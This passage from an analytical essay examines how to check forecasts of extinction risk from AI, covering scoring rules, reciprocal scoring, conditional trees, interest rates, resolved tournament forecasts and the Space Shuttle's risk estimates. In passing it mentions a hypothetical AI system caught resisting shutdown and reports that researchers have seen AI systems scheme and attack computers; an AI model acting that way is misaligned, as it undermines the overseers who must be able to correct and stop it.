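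Forecasting tournaments have rarely asked about low-probability events. According to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, the tournaments that identified the first superforecasters asked about events that seemed 10% to 90% likely, because easier questions wouldn't have separated good forecasters from bad ones. They write that nobody has tested how well superforecasting methods work on tail risks, and that there are sound statistical reasons to expect less benefit as events get rarer. Good general calibration can't replace such a test. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives examples of forecasts that are calibrated in the ordinary sense but not for extreme events.

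A 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues is a start. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reports that people judged low-probability events more accurately when researchers scored their answers than when researchers only asked for them. But 300 useful questions are hard to write, because the events must be independent. If the questions are about whether each of 300 banks will fail in the same year, a single financial crisis could decide most of the answers.

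A forecaster who passes such a test is good at estimating small probabilities of bankruptcies or earthquakes, but may still be bad at estimating the risk from AI. Someone who doesn't know the difference between 1% and 0.01% would probably make the same mistake about AI, but a bias that comes from fear of AI, or from wishful thinking about it, would never show up in questions about earthquakes. Even if G also rounds up to 1% when estimating the risk from AI, that couldn't explain an estimate of 10% or 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use questions that resolve by 2030 to see whether people who are good at forecasting five to eight years ahead have different views on long-run existential risk. That would help show whose estimates deserve more weight, but a good forecaster could still be wrong about extinction.

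### Reporting the top of one's range

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that scoring gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty and can never make up for it. They argue that because nobody has a precise estimate of the risk from AI, it is rational for forecasters to report the higher end of their range.

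For the person in the earlier example, who finds risks of 0.1% and 10% equally plausible, the expected penalty depends on the probability they report.

| Reported probability | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.350 |
| 1% | 0.242 |
| 5.05% | 0.200 |
| 10% | 0.216 |

Under the logarithmic score, the best report is 5.05%, the mean of the two figures, rather than the high end of the range. Reporting the low end brings a harsh penalty if the event happens, while reporting the high end brings a larger penalty than the mean would in the far more likely case that it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a footnote that the score rewards the mean.

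Their claim would be closer to the truth for forecasters who care more about avoiding a very bad score than about getting a good average. Lehmann notes that proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only from people who are neutral about risk. Someone who most wanted to avoid the worst possible logarithmic score would report 50% for everything, which greatly inflates small probabilities. But contests that pay only the top few forecasters can encourage them to understate small probabilities. If an event has a 5% chance, a contestant who says 0% will beat everyone who says 5% in 95% of cases.

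With extinction, the incentive to report a low number is even stronger, because a forecaster can collect the reward only if humanity survives. Lehmann describes the same problem for an employee who must estimate whether the firm will go bankrupt and gets paid only if it doesn't. The employee's best strategy is to report a probability of zero, whatever the real risk. So a promise to pay later for accurate forecasts of extinction would tend to make the forecasts too optimistic.

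Asking for a single number is also a problem because a person may believe only that the risk is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proposes a way to score a whole set of probabilities. Forecasts in that form would show how unsure people are and keep readers from mistaking a wide range for a confident 5%.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

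The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions to get around the problem of payment. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which the organizer divides forecasters with strong records into independent teams and pays each person according to how close they come to the other team's median forecast, so the organizer can pay within days, even for a question about 2100.

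Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other doesn't guarantee honest answers, but it can encourage them. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero and do no work. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always researches questions carefully, and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same answer, they do best by researching carefully too.

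Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win money for a good Brier score, and a second could win money for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were clearly more accurate than the control group. On another measure, which also used the participants' estimates of unusually low and high values, the second group was slightly less accurate than the first, a statistically significant difference.

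This is good evidence that predicting other people can motivate forecasters nearly as well as predicting events, at least for ordinary quantities a few weeks ahead. The most extreme probabilities in the experiment were 5% and 95%, so it didn't test tiny risks. Another limitation, Lehmann points out, is that the participants were trying to match superforecasters who were themselves trying to predict what would happen. With extinction, nobody on either team will ever learn the right answer, so each team can only try to match the other.

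Reciprocal scoring can fail to reveal an error that two teams share. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but the forecasters were too optimistic about total deaths. Their median prediction for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

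The method can also create a shared error. Someone who believes the risk from AI is 0.1% but expects the other team to say 3% will earn most by reporting 3%, and someone who believes it is 10% but expects the others to say 0.4% should report 0.4%. Karger and colleagues reply that people have no reason to expect biased answers from forecasters known to be well calibrated. This reply works for elections, but much less well for AI extinction, because no one has a track record of forecasting it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly argues that if enough low-quality forecasters take part, the good ones will predict their bad answers and everyone will converge on those. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of 19 participants admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the average difference was only about 15%.

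Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the XPT's published medians will make this worse. A forecaster who has to guess what others will say about AI can now look up a median, 0.38% or 3%, and adjust it slightly. Future estimates could then cluster more tightly even if no one has learned more about the risk.

Reciprocal scoring can still show that someone misjudges their peers in either direction, as it did with strong proponents of AI risk in the XPT, but not a bias that the teams share. Other methods that reward people for predicting one another have the same limitation. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of them and found little convincing evidence that they work. In one experiment, participants in a repeated matching game soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better, while people who received a flat fee were more honest.

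*Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* scores AI forecasters in a similar way, by comparing each language model's forecast with a combination of other models' forecasts. It finds that these scores correlate strongly with scores based on actual outcomes. The method "extremizes" the combination, pushing it toward 0 or 100%. That can improve forecasts on ordinary questions, where averages tend to be too cautious, but on a question about extinction it would favor low answers by design. For example, squaring the odds would turn an average of 5% into about 0.3%.

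### Contradictions between answers

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend validating such scores against logical coherence as well as accuracy. Coherence checks don't require waiting for an outcome. The probability of extinction by 2050 can't exceed the probability of extinction by 2100, and the probability of extinction by AI can't exceed that of extinction from any cause. If someone's answers break either rule, at least one answer must be wrong.

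Such checks can also identify questionable answers that break no rule. The XPT superforecasters' medians for AI extinction were 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050. A person who gave both answers in 2022 would be estimating an average annual risk more than a hundred times higher from 2030 to 2050 than before 2030. The AI experts' medians imply roughly a twentyfold increase. Either increase could be right if AI is about to become much more powerful, but someone without such a reason should raise the first figure or lower the second.

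A contradiction between two estimates usually doesn't show which one to change, but good evidence for one can show whether the other is too high or too low. A well-established figure for one component of a risk can show that an estimate of the total is too optimistic, as the asteroid estimate did for the public's 1 in 15 million. A well-established figure for something the catastrophe requires can show that an estimate is too pessimistic. For example, if someone thinks extinction by 2070 is possible only if AGI arrives first, and there is strong evidence that AGI has at most a 5% chance of arriving by then, an extinction estimate of 10% is too high.

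There is little solid evidence for a lower or upper limit on the probability of extinction from AI. Nobody has measured the frequency of any one route to it, so there is no useful minimum. People also don't agree on a low probability for any of the steps it requires. For example, in the adversarial collaboration after the XPT, even the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all important mental work by 2100.

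### Trees of conditional questions

Another approach is to connect the distant outcome to events that people will see sooner. To build a conditional tree, forecasters choose an early event that would change their estimate of the risk, then estimate the risk both if it happens and if it doesn't. They can add later events to each branch. The Forecasting Research Institute published a case study of this method for AI risk in August 2024. Karger and colleagues had earlier suggested using clusters of warning signs, each closely related to the long-run outcome but not to the other signs, so that every answer adds new information.

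Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 10% and the chance that an AI system will be caught resisting shutdown in a serious incident by 2030 at 30%. They would raise their extinction estimate to 24% if that happens and lower it to 4% if it doesn't. These estimates are consistent, because 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%. This person should expect a 30% chance of becoming more worried and a 70% chance of becoming less worried, with no change on average.

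A tree can therefore show bias by the forecaster's own standards. If the forecasts are right, ten independent questions like this one should produce about three alarming answers, and there is only about a 3% chance that all ten will be reassuring. The original estimate was probably too high if all ten are reassuring, and probably too low if six or seven are alarming.

An alarming outcome can be much stronger evidence than a reassuring one. If a worried person gives a warning sign a 30% chance and a sceptic gives it 1%, its appearance favors the worried person's view by 30 to 1. Its absence favors the sceptic's view by only 0.99 to 0.7, or about 1.4 to 1, so it would take about ten such absences to offset one appearance. Scoring could therefore reveal a sceptic's error suddenly but a worried person's only gradually.

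Scoring still can't test the final branch of a tree. Events before 2030 can show whether someone was right to expect a warning sign, but not whether the risk after such a sign is really 24%.

### Bets and interest rates

Market prices are not a reliable measure of extinction risk, though many people trust them more than surveys because traders lose money when they are wrong. A contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone would sell for almost nothing even if everyone thought the risk was 30%, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. A reader who took its price as a probability would be too optimistic.

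Economists have proposed ways to pay traders without waiting for an outcome. In the market described in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023), trading has some chance of ending after each prediction, and most participants are then paid according to how close they came to the final one. The final prediction is used because the last trader has seen everyone else's predictions and so should have the most information. But if most traders hold a false belief about AI, the last one probably will too.

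Interest rates might give an indirect answer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that people have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them. In both cases they would rather spend now, so borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) to persuade anyone to lend. In a simple version of the standard model, the real rate is roughly

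*r* = ρ + *h* + γ*g*,

where ρ is people's impatience, *h* is the annual probability of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

In the essay that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The first conclusion would count against many high estimates of near-term extinction. On March 31, 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had not shown up in interest rates, in the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

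Low interest rates are evidence against imminent, near-certain extinction, but not against a figure like Hinton's 10–20% over three decades. Under the formula, a 50% chance of extinction within ten years means an annual risk of nearly 7%, which would add almost seven percentage points to the interest rate and be easy to notice. A 10% chance over thirty years would add only about a third of a point, which ordinary changes in government borrowing or inflation policy could easily hide.

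Investors who fear extinction also have little power to move the price. Someone who spots a mistake in the market can normally profit by betting against it, but an investor who correctly expects everyone to die can benefit only by borrowing money and spending it beforehand. Banks limit how much anyone can borrow, and many worried people will prefer to keep their savings in case they are wrong.

Critics doubt even the link between AI-driven growth and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI will offer new goods that money can't buy today, such as much longer lives, people might save more to afford them. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which AI raises annual growth from 2% to 11%, while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly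 zero and the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. If that model is right, low interest rates don't rule out AI transforming the economy very soon.

High rates would be no easier to interpret, because expecting extinction and expecting rapid growth would both raise them. In the formula, with γ equal to 1, an extra percentage point of growth raises rates as much as an extra percentage point of annual extinction risk. If the standard model holds, the interest-rate test could therefore reveal a large pessimistic error about the next decade or two. It could hardly reveal an optimistic error, because anyone with a low estimate of the risk could attribute a rise in rates to growth.

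## Forecasts about AI that have come due

Many people who estimated extinction risk also made shorter-run forecasts that anyone can now check. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers, on subjects such as AI tests, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The answers can show whether the forecasters expected too much or too little of AI, a mistake that could have affected their estimates of extinction risk. But it isn't possible to tell from these answers whether 3% or 0.38% was the better estimate of the risk of extinction from AI.

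### AI and climate technology in the XPT

In 2022 both the experts and the superforecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

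| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. If they were independent, the chance of seeing all four would be about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 under the experts', so the results would favor the experts' view of AI by a factor of about 65. If the four could only happen together, they would count as one result and favor the experts by a factor of only two to four.

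The Olympiad question also exaggerates the error. Participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, so if progress had been slower than they expected, the question would still be open and would not be among the 38. The other three questions were about scores by June 2025, so they would have come due regardless of progress. For those three, the average is 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts, so both groups still underestimated AI.

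The participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. The participants therefore did not consistently underestimate new technology.

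In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have understood something about AI that the superforecasters missed, or specialists may tend to expect a lot of change in their own field, which happened to be right for AI. The AI experts' better forecasts of AI progress are therefore only moderate evidence for their higher estimates of AI risk. However, if AI progress creates danger and clean technology reduces it, the superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress and the climate experts' overestimates of clean technology progress both made the future look safer than it was.

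Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant subject were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring about the same as a participant at the 3rd percentile. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

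Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Even the median forecast did not beat the trend algorithm, though there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change one. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

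This result gives little support to the view that extinction forecasts are too high. Someone who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen would have done well, but would also give extinction a probability of zero. That forecast would look correct every time it was checked, however high the risk was, because nobody would be alive to check it after an extinction.

The correlations between the participants' accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is some evidence against the suspicion that people give high estimates of extinction risk because they are bad at forecasting in general, and it counts equally against the same suspicion about low estimates.

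It is weak evidence, though, because luck plays a big part in a score based on 38 questions. If luck caused nine tenths of the differences between people's scores, a real correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would show up as only about 0.09. A sample of 169 people is too small to distinguish that from zero. Most of the 38 questions also weren't about AI, and accurately forecasting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with understanding AI.

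### Predictions made after ChatGPT

LEAP's panelists have also underestimated AI progress, even though they knew how much attention and money had flowed into AI after ChatGPT came out, which the XPT's participants could not have known. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP's panelists forecast the best score that AI would achieve on a set of very hard programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

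A reader pointed out that this apparent leap of five years' progress in a few weeks depended on very few problems. GPT-5.2 solved 5 out of 15. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI had already solved. The experts' forecast was still too low, though a few lucky answers could have greatly changed the size of the error.

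METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete gives a similar result. METR sorts software tasks by how long they take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When LEAP's spring survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR announced that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

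Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress over one year. Their median forecasts for five tests were fairly good and did not consistently underestimate AI. They were almost exactly right about very hard mathematics problems (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and machine learning research tasks. They were somewhat too high on ordinary programming problems (88% against 80.9%) and too low on computer use (60% against 72.6%) and cybersecurity (62% against 82%).

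Most of these forecasters were young AI professionals who expected very rapid progress, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. So people with a high p(doom) can forecast the technology well, at least over one year. But among them, those who expected such AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Accurate forecasts of the next year's test scores therefore did not show who was right about how soon AI would overtake people, and were even weaker evidence of how dangerous that would be.

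### Two mathematics prizes

LEAP also asked about the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. When Murphy and colleagues published the panel's forecasts in November 2025, mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert put the chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve it, at about 10% by 2027, about 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

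AI solved two of the problems within a year. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). OpenAI had set the system to work on all six open problems. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said "We didn't expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof while working with the company's AI model Claude (Kai Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026).

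The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked it.

It is hard to tell how wrong the LEAP panel was. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. He therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. On his reading of the rules, the 2027 question will resolve as "no", and the experts who gave 10% will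 lose points for being too high, even though AI solved two problems more than a year before the deadline.

The prize rules might also explain why the panel's medians for 2030 were only about 20%. Some panelists may have expected a proof by then but not a prize, while others probably never read the rules. Mayland suspected instead that other panelists might never have seen a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to judge whether this was a serious prediction or hype, and he gave it a lot of weight. Hassabis was wrong about which company would be first, but his timing was off by only a few months.

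LEAP's experts generally expect much slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. It is sensible to discount predictions from people who profit when others believe them, but in this case a large discount made the forecast worse. One accurate prediction doesn't show that company leaders are usually right, and people are more likely to remember the leaders' good predictions than their bad ones.

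The same caution applies to any list of events that came sooner than expected. A forecast date of 2035 can be shown to be too late as soon as the event happens, but it can't be shown to be too early until 2035 has passed. For example, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) asks when an AI working independently will solve one and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026 the median of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. People who expected the event decades later may soon be proved wrong, but if progress had stalled, the question would have stayed open for years. Questions with a fixed date, such as next year's score on a test, are a fairer sample.

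LEAP's panelists have since raised their expectations. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, they estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups.

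A single upward revision doesn't prove that the earlier forecasts were biased, since good forecasters change their minds when they learn something new. But if their forecasts are unbiased, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If the panel keeps revising upward, it is reacting too slowly to the evidence. Two surveys are too few to show this, and the revisions went in both directions, with 15% of participants raising their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowering it by more than one.

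### Whether faster progress means more danger

Underestimating AI progress would lead people to underestimate the risk if more capable AI is more dangerous. LEAP's experts think it is. Their median probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose someone accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance. The overall risk is then

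0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%.

If that person had badly underestimated AI, and should have given rapid progress a 75% chance, the risk would be

0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10% = 8%.

On these assumptions, a large mistake about the speed of AI would cut the estimated risk in half. It could not reduce a 10% risk to 0.1%, because the risk is 2% even in the slow scenario.

This calculation is only an illustration, since medians don't combine exactly. It also exaggerates the effect by leaving out LEAP's moderate scenario, because in reality some of the probability would shift between neighboring scenarios. The weights of 25% and 75% are invented. The original announcement of LEAP gave 23% for rapid progress, but the corrected version of *Introducing LEAP* makes clear that this was a prediction of how panelists would vote, so it can't replace the invented weights.

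The biggest problem is that nobody has tested the 2% and 10% estimates. People who learn that progress is rapid may also learn something about how dangerous rapid progress is. If they see less trouble than they feared over several years of it, they might lower their estimate for the rapid scenario from 10% to 5%. With a 75% chance of rapid progress, the overall risk would then be 4.25%, almost the same as before they noticed their mistake. If they see more trouble than they feared, both corrections will raise their estimate of the overall risk.

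The XPT's superforecasters provide another way to estimate the effect. They gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. In the follow-up survey, their median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was 0.225% overall and 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. These figures imply a risk of about 0.11% if AGI doesn't arrive by then.

LEAP's superforecasters expect AGI much sooner. In spring 2026 they gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2047 if that happens. This implies about a 40% chance by 2047. The two projects defined AGI differently and surveyed different people, but if the XPT's superforecasters had also given AGI a 40% chance, their extinction estimate would have risen from 0.225% to about 0.47%. Certainty about AGI would have raised it to 1%, only half of the experts' overall estimate in the same survey.

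If the superforecasters were wrong only about the pace of AI, their estimate of extinction risk was too low by a factor of about two to four. An error of ten times or more would mean they also misjudged what happens after AGI arrives.

The two mistakes could have a common cause. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Anyone who underestimated AI's test scores because of that assumption has reason to trust it less when it also makes a catastrophe seem unlikely. A sceptic can reply that rapid gains in test scores don't imply equally rapid changes in the world. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because companies must deal with regulators and build physical equipment before new abilities have much effect. He made this argument about self-driving taxis, which he expected to provide 2.2% of American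 ride-hailing trips in 2027, while LEAP's median expert expected 7.3%.

The evidence on that reply is mixed. Clean technology spread more slowly than the XPT's participants expected, as the comparison with a battery would suggest. But people were paying for AI much sooner than even a group of enthusiasts had predicted. In the survey that Epoch AI describes, the median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The starting figure in the survey was outdated, which explains some of the error, but even with the right one, the growth rates that many forecasters used would have led to at most about $19 billion.

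### Forecasts of danger and harm

Checking forecasts of harm directly would be more informative, but very few have come due, and most of those concern how dangerous AI could be rather than damage it has done. In the 2025 survey, people forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models in four areas. OpenAI rated the danger in each area as low, medium, high or critical.

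| Change in OpenAI's rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

All three ratings that the survey could check went up. By the forecasters' own estimates, there was about a 12% chance of this if the three ratings were independent, so it is at most weak evidence that they underestimated the danger. The optimistic error is still notable because the forecasters were an unusually worried group.

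OpenAI's rating for weapons would rise to high if a model could help an expert develop a new kind of threat or help someone with only basic training create a known one. In their explanations, many forecasters doubted that AI could do either. They seem to have been right about new threats, but GPT-5.2 apparently did give beginners a lot of help.

Other forecasters made a similar mistake about biology. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, who thought recent AI abilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had not expected AI to cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so by early 2025. They clearly underestimated how soon AI would gain a dangerous ability, one that could help cause an epidemic. But nobody has checked the forecast that this ability makes an epidemic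 two to five times as likely.

OpenAI's ratings also differ from measurements of harm because the company decides them. It could raise a rating out of caution or, as some of the forecasters expected, keep it low to avoid scrutiny. Such forecasts also depend on OpenAI keeping the same categories, and the persuasion question disappeared when OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

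Before the 2024 elections, many commentators warned that AI-generated disinformation would overwhelm voters. This is one of the best-known fears about AI that did not come true on time. Fakes circulated, but nobody has shown that they decided a national election. That is evidence against people who predicted that AI would decide one that year, but weaker evidence about pessimists in general, because most of the warnings came without a probability.

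Researchers have seen AI systems scheme and attack computers. Such an incident shows that earlier estimates were too low only if someone had given it a low probability beforehand, and few people had published a probability for any particular kind of incident. People who had warned of this behavior may still feel that events have proved them right.

One checked forecast overestimated the public reaction to AI. Participants in the 2025 survey expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year, but the actual figure was about 0.6%. Some had predicted more than 5% because they thought AI would take jobs and worries about its safety would spread. This apparently pessimistic error could bias an estimate of extinction risk in either direction. Forecasters who expect AI to cause trouble quickly will tend to put the risk too high,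 while those who expect the public to become alarmed and demand precautions will tend to put it too low.

Forecasts of how governments will react to AI are also hard to score. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this did not count because the models had already been released. A forecaster who expected governments to act soon was arguably right about their willingness to intervene, but the suspension will not improve that forecaster's score.

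Forecasts that have not yet come due will provide better tests. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and even odds that it would happen by 2035 if it happened at all. That implies about a 31% chance by 2035. A single such event would be weak evidence about whether 31% was right, but forecasts of many smaller harms could reveal a consistent error much sooner.

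Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. For 2026, LEAP's median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. If losses kept growing at the rate they have since 2022, about 27% a year, they would reach roughly $27 billion in 2026, between the two forecasts. By 2031, however, they would reach about $87 billion, well above the experts' medians of $46 billion for slow progress and $70 billion for rapid progress.

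The experts may have good reasons to expect growth to slow, such as better defenses. But extending the trend was more accurate than most individual forecasters in the XPT, so the experts' figures for 2031 could well be too low. Even if they are, it would be hard to tell how much of the error was about AI, because the FBI's total includes frauds committed without it.

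## Risk estimates in other fields that could later be checked

Few forecasts of harm from AI can be checked yet, but experts in other fields have estimated the chance of rare or unprecedented disasters and later learned whether they happened. If engineers run the same risk many times, as with rocket launches, the number of failures can show whether their estimate was too low or too high. A forecast of a single famine or epidemic is harder to judge, because a disaster with a 30% chance usually doesn't happen, even when the forecast is right.

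### The Space Shuttle

When NASA first launched the Space Shuttle in 1981, it assured Americans that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Five years later the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

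NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, or about 1 in 68 flights. The chance of losing two or more was about one in a million if the managers' risk estimate was right, and 39% if the engineers' was.

The managers had evidence for a higher failure rate. A safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought careful inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that with people aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* reports that when a study put the failure rate of such boosters at about 1 in 40, NASA assumed 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 instead.

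Even an honest calculation would have underestimated the Space Shuttle's risk. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned over 30 years of flights to reconstruct the risk at each stage of the program. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that this put the risk of the first flight at about 1 in 12. By its calculation, the real risk just before the Challenger accident was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time, because analysts didn't know about the main dangers or underrated them.

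The reconstructed risk may be somewhat too high. NASA completed its first 24 shuttle flights without a loss, which would have had only about a 12% chance of happening if the risk were 1 in 12 per flight. Analysts also built the model after two accidents, when they knew which weaknesses to look for. But no plausible correction would bring the risk near 1 in 100,000.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle became little safer during its first 25 flights and improved substantially only after the accidents. Before Challenger, hot gas had repeatedly eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, and managers took each safe return as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. Some studies after Challenger still underestimated the risk many times over. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual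 Systems* (Williams, Ross and Nieberding) attributes much of this optimism to analysts who modeled broken parts but not the human mistakes behind most launch failures.

### Counting reactor accidents

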